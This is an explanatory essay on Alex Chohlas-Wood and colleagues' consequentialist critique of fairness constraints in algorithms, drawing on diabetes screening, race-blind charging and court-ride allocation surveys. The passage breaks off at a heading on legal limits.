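# Alex Chohlas-Wood on consequentialist fairness and the design of equitable algorithms

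## The question and the people behind the argument

Alex Chohlas-Wood is a computational social scientist at New York University who studies how governments use data and algorithms to make decisions about people. With co-authors including Sharad Goel and Madison Coots of Harvard and the Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko, he has argued for consequentialist fairness, the view that one should judge a decision policy by its expected outcomes, including how these are distributed across groups. In much of the research on fair algorithms, researchers instead write down a formal rule, such as equal error rates across racial groups, and require an algorithm to satisfy it whatever the results. Such a rule is called a fairness constraint, and Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors call designing algorithms around universal constraints the axiomatic approach.

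A program of free rides to court shows how the two approaches differ. When a defendant in the United States misses a court date, a judge typically issues a bench warrant, which orders police to arrest the person the next time they encounter them. The person can then spend days or weeks in jail. Many people who miss court give transportation as the reason. A public agency could pay for rides, but probably not for everyone. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Designing equitable algorithms* that Black residents of Boston tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents, so their rides cost more.

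Suppose a ride to court costs $10 for a white client and $20 for a Black client, because Black clients live farther away, and the agency has $10,000. If it spends the same amount on each group, which sounds fair, it buys 500 rides for white clients and 250 for Black clients. If it insists on equal numbers of rides, it can afford 333 for each group. If it wants as many rides as possible, it spends everything on white clients and buys 1,000. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) use a ride program like this as their main illustration in *Learning to be Fair*. They write that an agency following the existing literature might send rides to the people for whom a dollar does the most good while holding spending equal across racial groups. They object that this ignores how the constraint affects people. They would rather ask people how they weigh court appearances against an even spread of rides,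 and derive the policy from the answers.

Chohlas-Wood came to the subject through government work. He was director of analytics for the New York City Police Department before he earned a doctorate at Stanford and joined NYU's faculty, according to his NYU Steinhardt profile, *Alex Chohlas-Wood*. Since 2018 he has led, in various roles, the Computational Policy Lab, a research group that builds and tests software with public agencies. In one of its projects, which bears directly on the ride example, he tested whether automated reminders and similar nudges keep public defenders' clients out of jail. He also sits on a task force on artificial intelligence convened by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organization, according to its directory entry, *Alex Chohlas-Wood*.

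### Scores, thresholds and constraints

Most of the algorithms in this dispute produce a risk score, an estimated probability that a person has or will have some outcome, such as diabetes or a missed court date. To act on the score, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which a doctor orders a test or a judge detains a defendant. Ideally the threshold lies where expected benefit equals cost. If a test costs every patient *c*, in money and time off work, and brings a benefit *b* to those who turn out to have the disease, then a patient with risk *r* gains on average whenever *r* × *b* is larger than *c*, so the threshold is *c*/*b*. For diabetes screening, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues adopt a threshold of 1.5 percent from earlier medical research. In this simple model, that means finding one case is worth about 67 times the cost of one test.

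A single threshold treats people alike only if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. Scores are calibrated in this sense when people with the same risk score have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. For example, among loan applicants with an estimated 10 percent chance of default, Black and white applicants should default about equally often.

Calibration is desirable, but a lender can easily satisfy it while discriminating on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. As long as minority and majority applicants within each neighborhood default at similar rates, the bank's scores are calibrated. Yet the bank can use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighborhoods, which is close to the illegal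 practice of redlining.

In the 2023 article, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues sort the popular fairness constraints into three families:

- Blinding keeps race, gender or similar traits out of what an algorithm or a person sees. A race-blind diabetes calculator takes a patient's age and body mass index but not the patient's race.
- Equal decision rates require that the same share of each group receive a given decision. A clinic would have to refer the same proportion of Asian and white patients for testing.
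- Equal error rates require that mistakes fall evenly. The usual measure is the false negative rate: among people who have the condition or would benefit, the share whom the policy passes over. A clinic would have to miss the same proportion of diabetics in every group.

Spending parity means that average spending per person is equal across groups. It is closely related to equal decision rates but compares dollars instead of decisions.

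All of these constraints are appealing, but they tend to conflict with estimating risk well and applying one threshold to everyone. If diabetes is more common in one group than in another, a clinic using a threshold of 1.5 percent will send more of that group for testing and miss a different share of its cases. To equalize either figure, the clinic has to set a different threshold for each group. Blinding affects the risk estimates themselves, because a score that ignores race can be too low for one group and too high for another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that in diabetes screening, each family of constraint can leave some patients worse off in both the minority and the majority.

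### Constraints as ends and as rules of thumb

How people respond to such a finding depends on why they wanted the constraint. On a deontological view, a decision is right if it follows universal moral rules. Someone who holds this view may think it is wrong to base a patient's care on membership in a group the patient cannot leave, even when evidence shows that the patient would benefit. On a consequentialist view, a constraint is a rule of thumb, justified because it usually leads to good results, and a designer should drop it in any case where it burdens the people it was meant to protect.

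Chohlas-Wood and colleagues concede to the deontologist that both positions are defensible in theory. They ask people who impose constraints to say openly what is lost by imposing them, and they complain that the literature almost entirely lacks discussion of the reasons behind constraints. Nyarko raised the same question in an interview for Stanford Law School's *Rethinking Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asking whether a process that ignores race is desirable for its own sake or is a heuristic that often leads to fairer results. The wording of the 2023 article is less even-handed. It repeatedly describes strict adherence to constraints as "dogmatic", a word that someone who holds a moral principle would not use for it.

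The two positions also partly overlap. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues attribute several arguments to defenders of race-blind medicine, including that race-based tools reinforce damaging beliefs about inherent differences between races. That is a claim about consequences, so a consequentialist has to weigh it against missed diagnoses, which is difficult because missed diagnoses are much easier to count than damaging beliefs. Only the claim that deciding by group is wrong in itself does not depend on consequences. So a fair part of the disagreement over constraints is about which effects should be considered.

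### Earlier work on the cost of fairness

The argument grew out of research on pretrial detention. In 2017 Sam Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors published a paper that treated fair detention decisions as a constrained optimization problem, where the goal was to maximize public safety while satisfying a fairness constraint. Without the constraint, the best policy detained every defendant above a single risk threshold. Under several common definitions of fairness, the best policy needed a different threshold for each race and protected the public less well than the unconstrained policy.

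A year later Corbett-Davies and Goel turned this into a general critique, and thanked Chohlas-Wood among others for comments. They separate estimating risk from setting policy. The statistician's job is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected traits if these improve the estimate. Decision makers then choose an acceptable level of risk and treat similarly risky people similarly. Their standard example is gender. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal records, so a gender-neutral score overstates the risk that women pose and can push judges toward needlessly harsh decisions. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women and men for this reason.

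Corbett-Davies and Goel did not think a single threshold was right for every decision. A lender might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by holding different groups to different standards, and a university might want a diverse student body because all its students gain from one. The ride program is harder still, because the budget is fixed and a ride for one person means no ride for someone else. With accurate estimates, an agency can predict what each split of the money would achieve, but it still has to decide which split it prefers. The 2023 article, which draws heavily on a longer and more technical version of the 2018 paper, and *Learning to be Fair* both address that decision.

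### Hiding race from prosecutors

Yet Chohlas-Wood has spent years building a blinding tool, software that removes clues to race from police reports before a prosecutor decides whether to charge someone. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which put neutral labels in place of explicit mentions of race, physical details such as hair and eye color, the names of civilians and officers, and locations, so that the story still made sense. The prosecutor read the redacted report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor saw the whole file, including photographs and video, made the final decision, and had to explain any change of mind.

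Race helps a doctor estimate a patient's risk of diabetes, so hiding it from a diabetes calculator makes the estimate less accurate. But race should be almost irrelevant to whether the evidence supports a criminal charge, and the US Constitution forbids charges motivated by race. Blinding prosecutors to race therefore sacrifices little accuracy, and the interesting question is whether it changes any decisions.

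Blind review seems to have changed few charging decisions in the first office that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues studied. Prosecutors there reviewed a little over 400 cases blind and charged 57 percent of them, compared with 52 percent of the cases they reviewed in the ordinary way. After adjustment for the alleged crime, the suspect's history, the individual prosecutor and other factors, the odds of a charge under blind review were 0.9 times the odds under ordinary review, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. That interval is wide enough to include a fair-sized effect in either direction. Six years of earlier records gave better grounds for expecting no change, because the researchers found no statistically significant difference in them between the charging rates of Black or Hispanic suspects and those of comparable white suspects.

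After reading only the redacted report, prosecutors leaned toward charging in 68 percent of cases, 11 percentage points above the final charging rate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues thought it possible that removing personal details had made prosecutors harsher. Prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence than it did, or wanted to avoid having to explain a later switch from dismissal to charges.

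California's legislature adopted the idea anyway, passing a law in 2022, without a dissenting vote, that has required the state's prosecutors to conduct race-blind first reviews since January 2025. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report that a newer version of the tool, which runs on large language models, supported blind review in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. They tested whether the tool complied with the law and whether the law's requirements served its purpose. The state requires prosecutors' offices to redact names, explicit mentions of race and skin color, but not locations. By also removing locations and more kinds of physical description, the tool eliminated 43.1 percent of the predictive signal about race that remained after the redactions the law requires. Walia and colleagues conclude that algorithms are "computational instantiations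 of policy choices" and that people should evaluate them like any other policy, by whether they serve the goal behind them. The redaction results measure how well a model can guess a suspect's race, so they don't show how blind review affects what happens to suspects.

Critics of the law think the benefit will be small even if the redaction works. Brendon Woods, the chief public defender of Alameda County, said in *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) that prosecutors' cases still come from overpoliced neighborhoods and that prosecutors eventually learn the person's race anyway. Some public defenders want prosecutors to consider race as a mitigating factor. Chohlas-Wood agreed in the same article that blind charging does nothing about disparities in arrests, and added that his lab supplies the software but does not advocate the practice. "I want good outcomes,"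 he said, and a finding that blind charging had no effect would be "totally fine with me". Speaking to Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supports the evaluation, for *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors’ Decisions Race-Blind?*, he raised the possibility that a well-meant policy could make things worse.

To find out, Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomized trial in which a computer assigns each incoming case to blind or ordinary review. The registration, *Blind Justice*, shares its title with the earlier paper. The planned sample grew from 13,000 cases to about 49,000 at five sites (AEA RCT Registry, 2024). The main outcome is whether blind review narrows the gap in charging rates between Black or Hispanic arrestees and everyone else. The researchers also planned to check whether it changes overall charging rates, which would show if blind review makes prosecutors harsher,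 as the first pilot hinted. In their simulations, a trial of this size detected the main effect about 81 percent of the time, assuming that the gap started at 2.75 percentage points and that blinding removed nine-tenths of it. If the true gap is much smaller, as the first office's records suggest it may be in some places, the trial could easily miss the effect. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the trial had recently concluded, but did not report its results.

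## How fairness constraints can harm the groups they are meant to protect

The 2023 article's main evidence against fixed constraints is a worked example about screening for type 2 diabetes, which roughly one in ten Americans have. People who find out early can limit the damage to their heart, kidneys and eyes by changing their diet and exercising more. American clinics could test every adult if that were medically advisable, so testing one patient doesn't prevent another from being tested. Scarcity therefore can't explain any bad recommendations that a constraint leads to in this example.

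Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data from the 2011 to 2018 rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that combines interviews with blood tests. They kept about 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 who were not pregnant and had a body mass index between 18.5 and 50. They trained one model to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index alone, and another that added race and ethnicity. Then they compared the scores with the actual rates of diabetes and applied the 1.5 percent threshold.

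### Leaving race out of the calculator

Among people to whom the blind model gave a score of 1 percent, about 0.5 percent of white people and about 1.6 percent of Asian people had diabetes. The scores were also too low for Black and Hispanic patients. The model that included race did not have this problem.

Near the threshold, these errors change what a doctor recommends. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 gets a blind score of 1.15 percent and no test, though close to 2 percent of such patients have diabetes. A 40-year-old white patient with a body mass index of 20.5 gets a score of 1.9 percent and a test, though 1.3 percent of such patients have diabetes. Across the sample, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would have one whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them.

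### Equal rates and unequal risks

If its risk estimates include race, a clinic that tests everyone with a risk above 1.5 percent will test 76 percent of white patients, 88 percent of Black patients, 90 percent of Hispanic patients and 93 percent of Asian patients, or about 85 percent of people overall. To equalize decision rates, it would test the riskiest 85 percent of each group, which lowers the cut-off to about 1 percent for white patients and raises it to about 2.5 percent for Asian patients. White patients with a risk between 1 and 1.5 percent would then get tests they are better off without, and Asian patients with a risk between 1.5 and 2.5 percent would go without tests they need. Any common rate between 76 and 93 percent causes both kinds of error, and a rate outside that range means too many or too few tests for most groups.

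Requiring equal false negative rates has a similar effect. Under the single threshold, the clinic misses 1.7 percent of white people with diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian people with diabetes. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues equalize the two rates at 0.7 percent by testing white patients whose risk is above 0.9 percent and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5 percent. A clinic that adopted this rule to protect minorities would find more diabetes in white patients and less in Asian patients.

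A hypothetical example shows how requiring a clinic to miss the same share of cases in two groups can harm one of them. Suppose group A has 1,000 people with a 1 percent risk of diabetes and 1,000 with a 4 percent risk, while group B has 1,000 people at 1 percent and 3,000 at 4 percent. The clinic tests everyone whose risk is above 1.5 percent, so it treats people with the same risk identically, but it tests half of group A and three-quarters of group B. It misses ten cases in each group, which is 20 percent of the 50 cases in group A but only 8 percent of the 130 cases in group B. To lower group A's share to 8 percent, the clinic would have to test about 600 of its low-risk members, who would on average be worse off for being tested, while turning away members of group B with the same risk.

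Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. To see whether a clinic holds two groups to the same standard, one must look at patients on the margin, whose risk is close to the cut-off. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off, so it changes with the mix of risks in the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same problem has long affected tests for discrimination by human decision makers, because a gap in error rates can come from differences in underlying risk as well as from prejudice.

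Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, repeated the exercise for lung cancer, where the usual threshold for a scan is a risk of 2 percent. At that threshold, a clinic would miss 44 percent of Hispanic people with lung cancer and 10 percent of Black people with it. To bring both rates to about 15 percent, it would have to lower the threshold to 1.1 percent for Hispanic people and raise it to 2.3 percent for Black people. The lower threshold would find many more cancers in Hispanic people, but Coots, Linn and colleagues count it as a loss because, at such low risks, the expected pain, complications and cost outweigh the expected benefit. Their conclusion assumes that 2 percent is the right threshold for everyone.

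### Causal definitions of fairness

Blinding removes only the direct influence of race. A college that doesn't see an applicant's race still sees their test score, which race may have affected through the schools they attended. Some researchers have therefore proposed causal definitions of fairness, which either limit indirect influence too or compare what would happen to people under different decisions. Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2022) studied the effects of using these definitions in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*.

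In one simulation, a college had 100,000 applicants for a fixed number of places, and its decision makers wanted more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. Admitting an applicant was worth *r* + *λ* if the applicant belonged to that group and *r* otherwise, where *r* is the applicant's chance of graduating and *λ*, which is zero or more, is the weight on diversity. Decision makers could disagree about *λ*, but every causal definition of fairness tested led to a policy that all of them would reject, because another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

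They then proved that, for most of the definitions, this happens with almost every possible population of applicants. One definition, counterfactual equalized odds, requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate, and also among those who would not. An efficient college admits everyone above some cut-off in each group. With two groups, the number of places and the first requirement together determine both cut-offs, so the college can meet the second requirement only by coincidence.

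A stricter definition, counterfactual fairness, requires that applicants have the same chance of admission as they would have had if their race had been different. In the college example, this forces the college to hold a lottery. For the applicants most likely to get in, the chance of admission must equal the average chance across all the test scores they might have had as members of the other group. That average can match the highest chance only if each of those scores gives the same chance. So if a change of race could have turned any score into any other, every applicant must have the same chance, regardless of score.

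Counterfactual predictive parity is a partial exception. It requires only that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated is the same across races. An efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it, though not under conditions like those in the college example.

The theorem covers people who care about graduates and diversity and differ only in how they weigh them. It does not apply to someone who thinks race should not influence admissions, even indirectly, whatever the results. The better policies also generally use a different cut-off for each race, and American courts scrutinize explicit uses of race closely.

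### Biased data and the case for comparing error rates

A score can also mislead when the data record the wrong thing, a problem called label bias. NHANES participants reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and they also had a blood test. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the diagnoses alone, its scores were too low for every group, and especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model included race. People who rarely see a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis, and Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients in similar health. Checking calibration against the same diagnoses would not reveal the bias. The researchers could see it only because every participant had a blood test.

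Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that error rates are useful for auditing some systems. Earlier studies found that speech recognition programs made twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, and that programs for identifying gender from photographs did worst on dark-skinned women. Nobody expects one group's speech or faces to be inherently harder to classify, so a gap in errors probably means that the developers had too little data from that group. Diabetes risk does differ between groups, so Chohlas-Wood and colleagues think a gap in error rates is of little use for judging diabetes predictions.

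The legal scholar Deborah Hellman thinks such gaps matter more widely. Her main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) starts from the idea that every decision rule balances false positives against false negatives. Criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting one innocent person, while airport security searches many harmless travelers to avoid missing one terrorist. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only probable guilt for Black defendants would discriminate. A difference between races in the ratio of false positives to false negatives could be a sign of a similar double standard.

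Hellman cites Corbett-Davies and Goel on infra-marginality, and agrees that different ratios do not prove unfairness, since they can arise when the groups differ in risk. But she thinks they are a reason to investigate. The data may be wrong, as when arrests stand in for crimes and police arrest some groups more readily. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, as when a score counts dropping out of school against people whose schools were bad. Hellman would rather make the scores more accurate, if necessary by using race, than force the ratios to be equal, so she agrees with Chohlas-Wood and colleagues about blinding. The philosopher Robert Long is less sympathetic to comparing errors, and in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) he rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

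Diabetes screening is an easy case for the critics of error rates, because a blood test shows who has the disease and a high score leads to an offer of help. Hellman's reasons for investigating are much stronger in the case of COMPAS, where no test shows who has committed a crime and a high score can keep someone in jail.

Comparing error rates can also be useful in medicine. Official American guidelines for lung cancer screening use age and smoking history, and earlier studies found that they missed Black people with lung cancer more often than white people with it. Coots, Linn and colleagues object that this comparison ignores differences in risk. But in their own analysis, Black people have the highest risk, and a single threshold on the risk score misses them least often. If differences in risk fully explained the gap, we would expect the guidelines to miss fewer Black patients too. They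 miss more, which suggests that they underestimate Black smokers' risk, a problem researchers noticed by comparing error rates.

### How large the harm is

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report how many patients get the wrong recommendation, but not how much harm each mistake does. The testing threshold of 1.5 percent allows a rough estimate. If finding a case of diabetes has a value of 1, the threshold implies that a test has a burden of 0.015. Someone with a 2 percent risk who isn't tested therefore loses 0.02 − 0.015, or 0.005. Testing 200 such people would find about four cases, with a total burden equal to the value of finding three. If all the Asian patients for whom the blind calculator wrongly recommends no test had a 2 percent risk, the total loss would equal the value of finding about 7 cases per 10,000 Asian patients.

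The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the harm from equal decision rates. About 8 percent of Asian patients would lose a worthwhile test, and none of them has a risk much above 2.5 percent, so each loses at most about 0.01. The total loss is therefore no more than about 8 per 10,000 Asian patients. For white patients, the limit is about 4.5 per 10,000.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, applied this reasoning to three other diseases. The team, which included Coots and Goel from the 2023 article, started with established risk models that include race. To remove race, they averaged the scores a patient would get as a member of each group, weighting each score by how common that group is among otherwise similar people. Then they calculated how much patients gain when doctors use the original scores instead.

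| Decision | Risk threshold | Patients with the same recommendation either way | Gain from including race, per 10,000 people | Benefit already achieved without race, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

The gains are small, at most 17 per 10,000 for any racial group and disease, even though removing race made the scores much less accurate for some groups. Most patients are far enough from the threshold that a better score does not change the recommendation. Those whose recommendation changes are close to the threshold, where by definition a patient has little to gain or lose.

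Including race in risk scores matters more when care is scarce, because the cut-off then depends on how much treatment is available and may exclude people who would benefit greatly. If only the quarter of patients at highest risk of cardiovascular disease could have statins, including race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients would gain from scores without race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues also assumed that treatment is equally valuable to everyone who needs it and that the original scores were accurate. If some groups benefit more from early treatment, including race could be worth more than they found. If the data have label bias, including race could make the scores worse.

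According to the 2023 article, blind diabetes scores lead to poorer care for patients in every group. They do, but the average loss is small where care is plentiful, and a fairly modest benefit from blinding could outweigh it.

### Race in medicine

Defenders of race-blind medicine argue that it avoids reinforcing damaging beliefs about race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take this argument more seriously than the case for equal error rates, which they find hard to justify by its consequences in diabetes screening. They add that such beliefs could hurt patients who already distrust the health system, and they agree that ignoring race is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks. They ask designers to check in every case whether the scores are calibrated and, if not, how the miscalibration affects decisions.

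Removing race can also help minority patients directly. Doctors judge a patient's lung function by comparing it with what is normal for similar people. Older formulas set a lower normal value for Black patients, so doctors could mistake disease for good health. In 2023 the main European and American societies of lung specialists endorsed formulas without race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, reports that researchers estimate the change has improved early diagnosis of lung disease in Black people, and that there is evidence it may also improve their access to transplants. A formula can accurately predict normal lung function for each race and still hide disease if poor living conditions have damaged the lungs of people it counts as normal.

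Surveys suggest that most patients are comfortable with doctors using race. In *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) analyzed a September 2024 online YouGov survey of 1,750 American adults. The survey included extra Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents and used weights to make the results nationally representative. About 80 percent of respondents wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20 percent wanted race left out. Opposition was higher among Black (29 percent) and Hispanic (30 percent) respondents than among Asian and white respondents (17 percent each). Only 8 percent were uncomfortable if the doctor explained how and why race was used, compared with 31 percent if the doctor used it without asking.

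Adibi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, surveyed 994 people in 43 countries in January 2026. They recruited volunteers through the online platform Prolific, with quotas for sex and race. The sample was varied but did not represent any country's population, and half the respondents were 32 or younger. Only 13 percent agreed that doctors should never use race or ethnicity. For calculators of lung function, kidney function and heart risk, 40 to 48 percent preferred race-specific versions, and 17 to 28 percent preferred versions without race. But many did not feel that the racial categories described them well, including 43 percent for the heart calculator.

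Both surveys also covered replacing race with other social information. In the American survey, 9 percent were uncomfortable with a cancer calculator that used race, 22 percent with one that used zip code, and 39 percent with one that used income. The international respondents were also much less comfortable with postal codes than with race. If patients' preferences matter, these answers are a reason against blinding. But they don't show whether using race affects how doctors think about their patients, and the people most opposed to using race belong to groups that the more accurate scores are supposed to help.

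Direct published criticism of the 2023 article appears to be scarce. Some critics of the wider research on fair algorithms share the article's interest in outcomes but want to study them more directly. The economist Maximilian Kasy, for example, argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024) that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision makers, such as profit, and that researchers should measure how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between and within groups. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

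That criticism applies to the diabetes example, which calculates who should have a test but does not track whether they had it or whether it improved their health. Breast cancer shows how much can depend on those later steps. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues note that Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but die of it at a 40 percent higher rate.

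## Asking people how to trade efficiency against equal treatment

A public defender's office with a fixed budget for rides to court, unlike a clinic that screens for diabetes, has no policy that is best for everyone, so somebody has to decide who goes without a ride. Some agencies face this problem. Safety and Justice Challenge's *Removing Barriers to Pretrial Appearance* (2021) describes Court Ride, a free ride program that public agencies in Minneapolis and surrounding Hennepin County set up with a local health technology company.

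In *Learning to be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used records from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, to work out what would happen if an office cared only about efficiency. The office would give each client a score:

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance of appearing without one) ÷ cost of the ride

It would then send rides to the clients with the highest scores until the money ran out. Suppose a ride costs $5 a mile in each direction and guarantees that the client appears. One client lives two miles from court and has a 70 percent chance of appearing without a ride, so a ride adds 30 percentage points for $20. Another lives five miles away and has a 50 percent chance, so a ride adds 50 points for $50. The first client gets the ride, although a ride would raise the second client's chance of appearing by more.

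The records covered 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023. The researchers estimated each client's chance of appearing without help from age, race, past appearances, the seriousness of the charge, distance from court and hearing date. Vietnamese residents, one of the county's largest minorities, tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents. With a budget of $50,000 a year, the efficient policy would spend an average of $6.86 on each white client and $4.54 on each Vietnamese client, about a third less.

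### The price of an even split

To see how many court appearances would be lost by closing such a gap, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a fictional city for their 2023 article. The city has 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents with court dates, the Black residents live farther from court on average, and the agency has $10,000 for rides. For each way of dividing the rides between the two groups, the researchers calculated the largest number of extra court appearances the budget could produce. The results form a curve, which they treat as a Pareto frontier, the set of policies where improving one goal means giving up some of another. They later showed survey respondents five points on the curve and described each extra appearance as a person who avoids jail.

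| Option | Share of rides going to Black residents | Black people who avoid jail | White people who avoid jail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
| B | 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| C | 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| D | 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| E | 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Option B is the efficient policy. Moving from B to C, an even split, loses only 20 appearances, but moving from C to D loses another 90, and from D to E another 100. The first steps lose few appearances because, near the top of the curve, the last dollar spent on each group produces about the same number of appearances. Farther along, the agency has to pass over white clients whom a ride would help a great deal and pay for long rides for Black clients who would probably have come anyway.

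A fairness constraint selects one point on the curve. Requiring equal numbers of rides leads to option C, requiring equal spending leads to a different point, and requiring equal false negative rates can lead to a third. An agency that adopts any of these rules is also deciding how many appearances to give up, perhaps without knowing the number.

This complaint is weaker than the one about diabetes screening, where a constraint could leave some patients in every group worse off without helping anyone else. Moving from B to C keeps 135 more Black people out of jail and sends 155 more white people there, and a reasonable person could want that. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues agree that no single option is correct.

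The frontier also depends on the goals. For someone who wants more court appearances and a more even division of rides, it runs only from B to C. A is worse than B on both counts, and D and E are worse than C on both. Anyone who chooses D or E must have another goal, perhaps to make up for the harm that courts and police have done to Black residents.

### What people chose

For the first survey, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues recruited 144 Americans through Prolific, with a mix of sex, age and ethnicity close to that of the US population. Respondents read about the fictional city and picked one of the five options. The even split was the most common choice, and only 19 percent chose the efficient policy (with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points). On average, respondents wanted 55 percent of the rides to go to Black residents.

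The choices give a rough measure of how respondents weigh Black people's freedom against white people's. A respondent who cares only about how many people of each race avoid jail, and who prefers C to B, must value one Black person's freedom at least 1.15 times as much as a white person's. Preferring D to C requires a ratio of at least 2.2, and preferring E to D requires at least 3.5.

The second survey, in *Learning to be Fair*, had 297 respondents from the same platform. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues based it on a new simulation with a budget of $50,000, in which everyone had a 75 percent chance of appearing if they got no ride. This time the even option meant equal spending. A large majority of respondents would give up some appearances to spend more on Black clients. Democrats and Republicans had similar average preferences, close to equal spending, but people within each party disagreed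 widely. The pattern was much the same across genders and racial groups.

The surveys only partly support the conclusion by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues that fixed constraints risk producing policies stakeholders do not want. Opinions varied so much that any single rule would disappoint many people, but the typical answer in both surveys was at or near the policy a parity rule would have produced. In the first survey, requiring the same number of rides for each group would have pleased more respondents than any of the alternatives.

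We also can't tell from the answers why people liked the even split. Some may believe in equal shares on principle and would have chosen them however many appearances were lost. Others may have decided that losing 20 appearances was a small sacrifice. The case for asking people about consequences depends on many respondents being of the second kind. The researchers could have found out by showing some respondents a larger loss from the even split than they showed others, but each survey used a single curve. The even split was also the middle option of five, and people who are unsure often choose the middle. In the second survey, the researchers reversed the order of the options for some respondents, which guards against a preference for whatever comes first, but the even split was still in the middle.

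The descriptions also exaggerated the stakes, because many people who miss court never go to jail for it. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* that only half of the Santa Clara clients who received bench warrants between 2019 and 2021 went to jail within two years of the missed date. Respondents who knew this might have cared less about the total and more about how it was split.

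People may also hesitate to say openly how they would trade one racial group's interests against another's. For real programs, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest inferring the trade-off indirectly, from stakeholders' choices between pairs of realistic scenarios.

### Whose preferences count

The respondents were members of an online panel with nothing to gain or lose from a ride program in an imaginary city. A real program affects the defendants who might go to jail, their families, victims waiting for a trial, court staff and taxpayers, and these people may want different things. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the relevant stakeholders is difficult and that there is no general rule for doing so. They describe preferences as only one input into a policy decision.

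In *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, Card and Smith (2020) also object to the usual fairness constraints, because these consider only the people about whom an algorithm makes decisions, and only the immediate effects on them. But they doubt that consequentialism can tell anyone what to do. Nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and adding it all up hides how unequally it is distributed. People can also disagree about what a policy will cause and how much the distant future matters. Card and Smith conclude that any choice of what to value is political. They want decision makers to seek out many points of view, "not for a reductive utilitarian calculus", but to learn how opinions differ.

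Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose turning stated preferences into a utility function and having a computer find the policy that scores highest. Their formula can penalize gaps between groups, which addresses the complaint about adding up well-being, but it doesn't specify how to combine the views of people who disagree. In the first survey, the most popular option gave Black residents 50 percent of the rides, while the average answer was 55 percent, which was not among the options. A vote and an average would therefore lead to different policies. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues contrast their method with research on fair division, which tries to settle disputes between people with competing preferences. Their method starts from the preferences of a single social planner, so somebody has to reconcile the stakeholders' preferences before the calculation begins.

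A majority might also want something unjust. If most respondents had chosen option A, a planner who followed them would have given Black residents a tenth of the rides and kept fewer people out of jail than option B would have. Because preferences are only one input, the planner could refuse to follow the majority, but Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do not explain what would justify refusing. One possible test, which Card and Smith mention, is whether a way of valuing outcomes is disinterested. That test would exclude most of the reasons anyone could have for choosing A. The method would then also rely on a moral principle that holds whatever the respondents say, which is what defenders of constraints wanted.

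### Legal limits on using race

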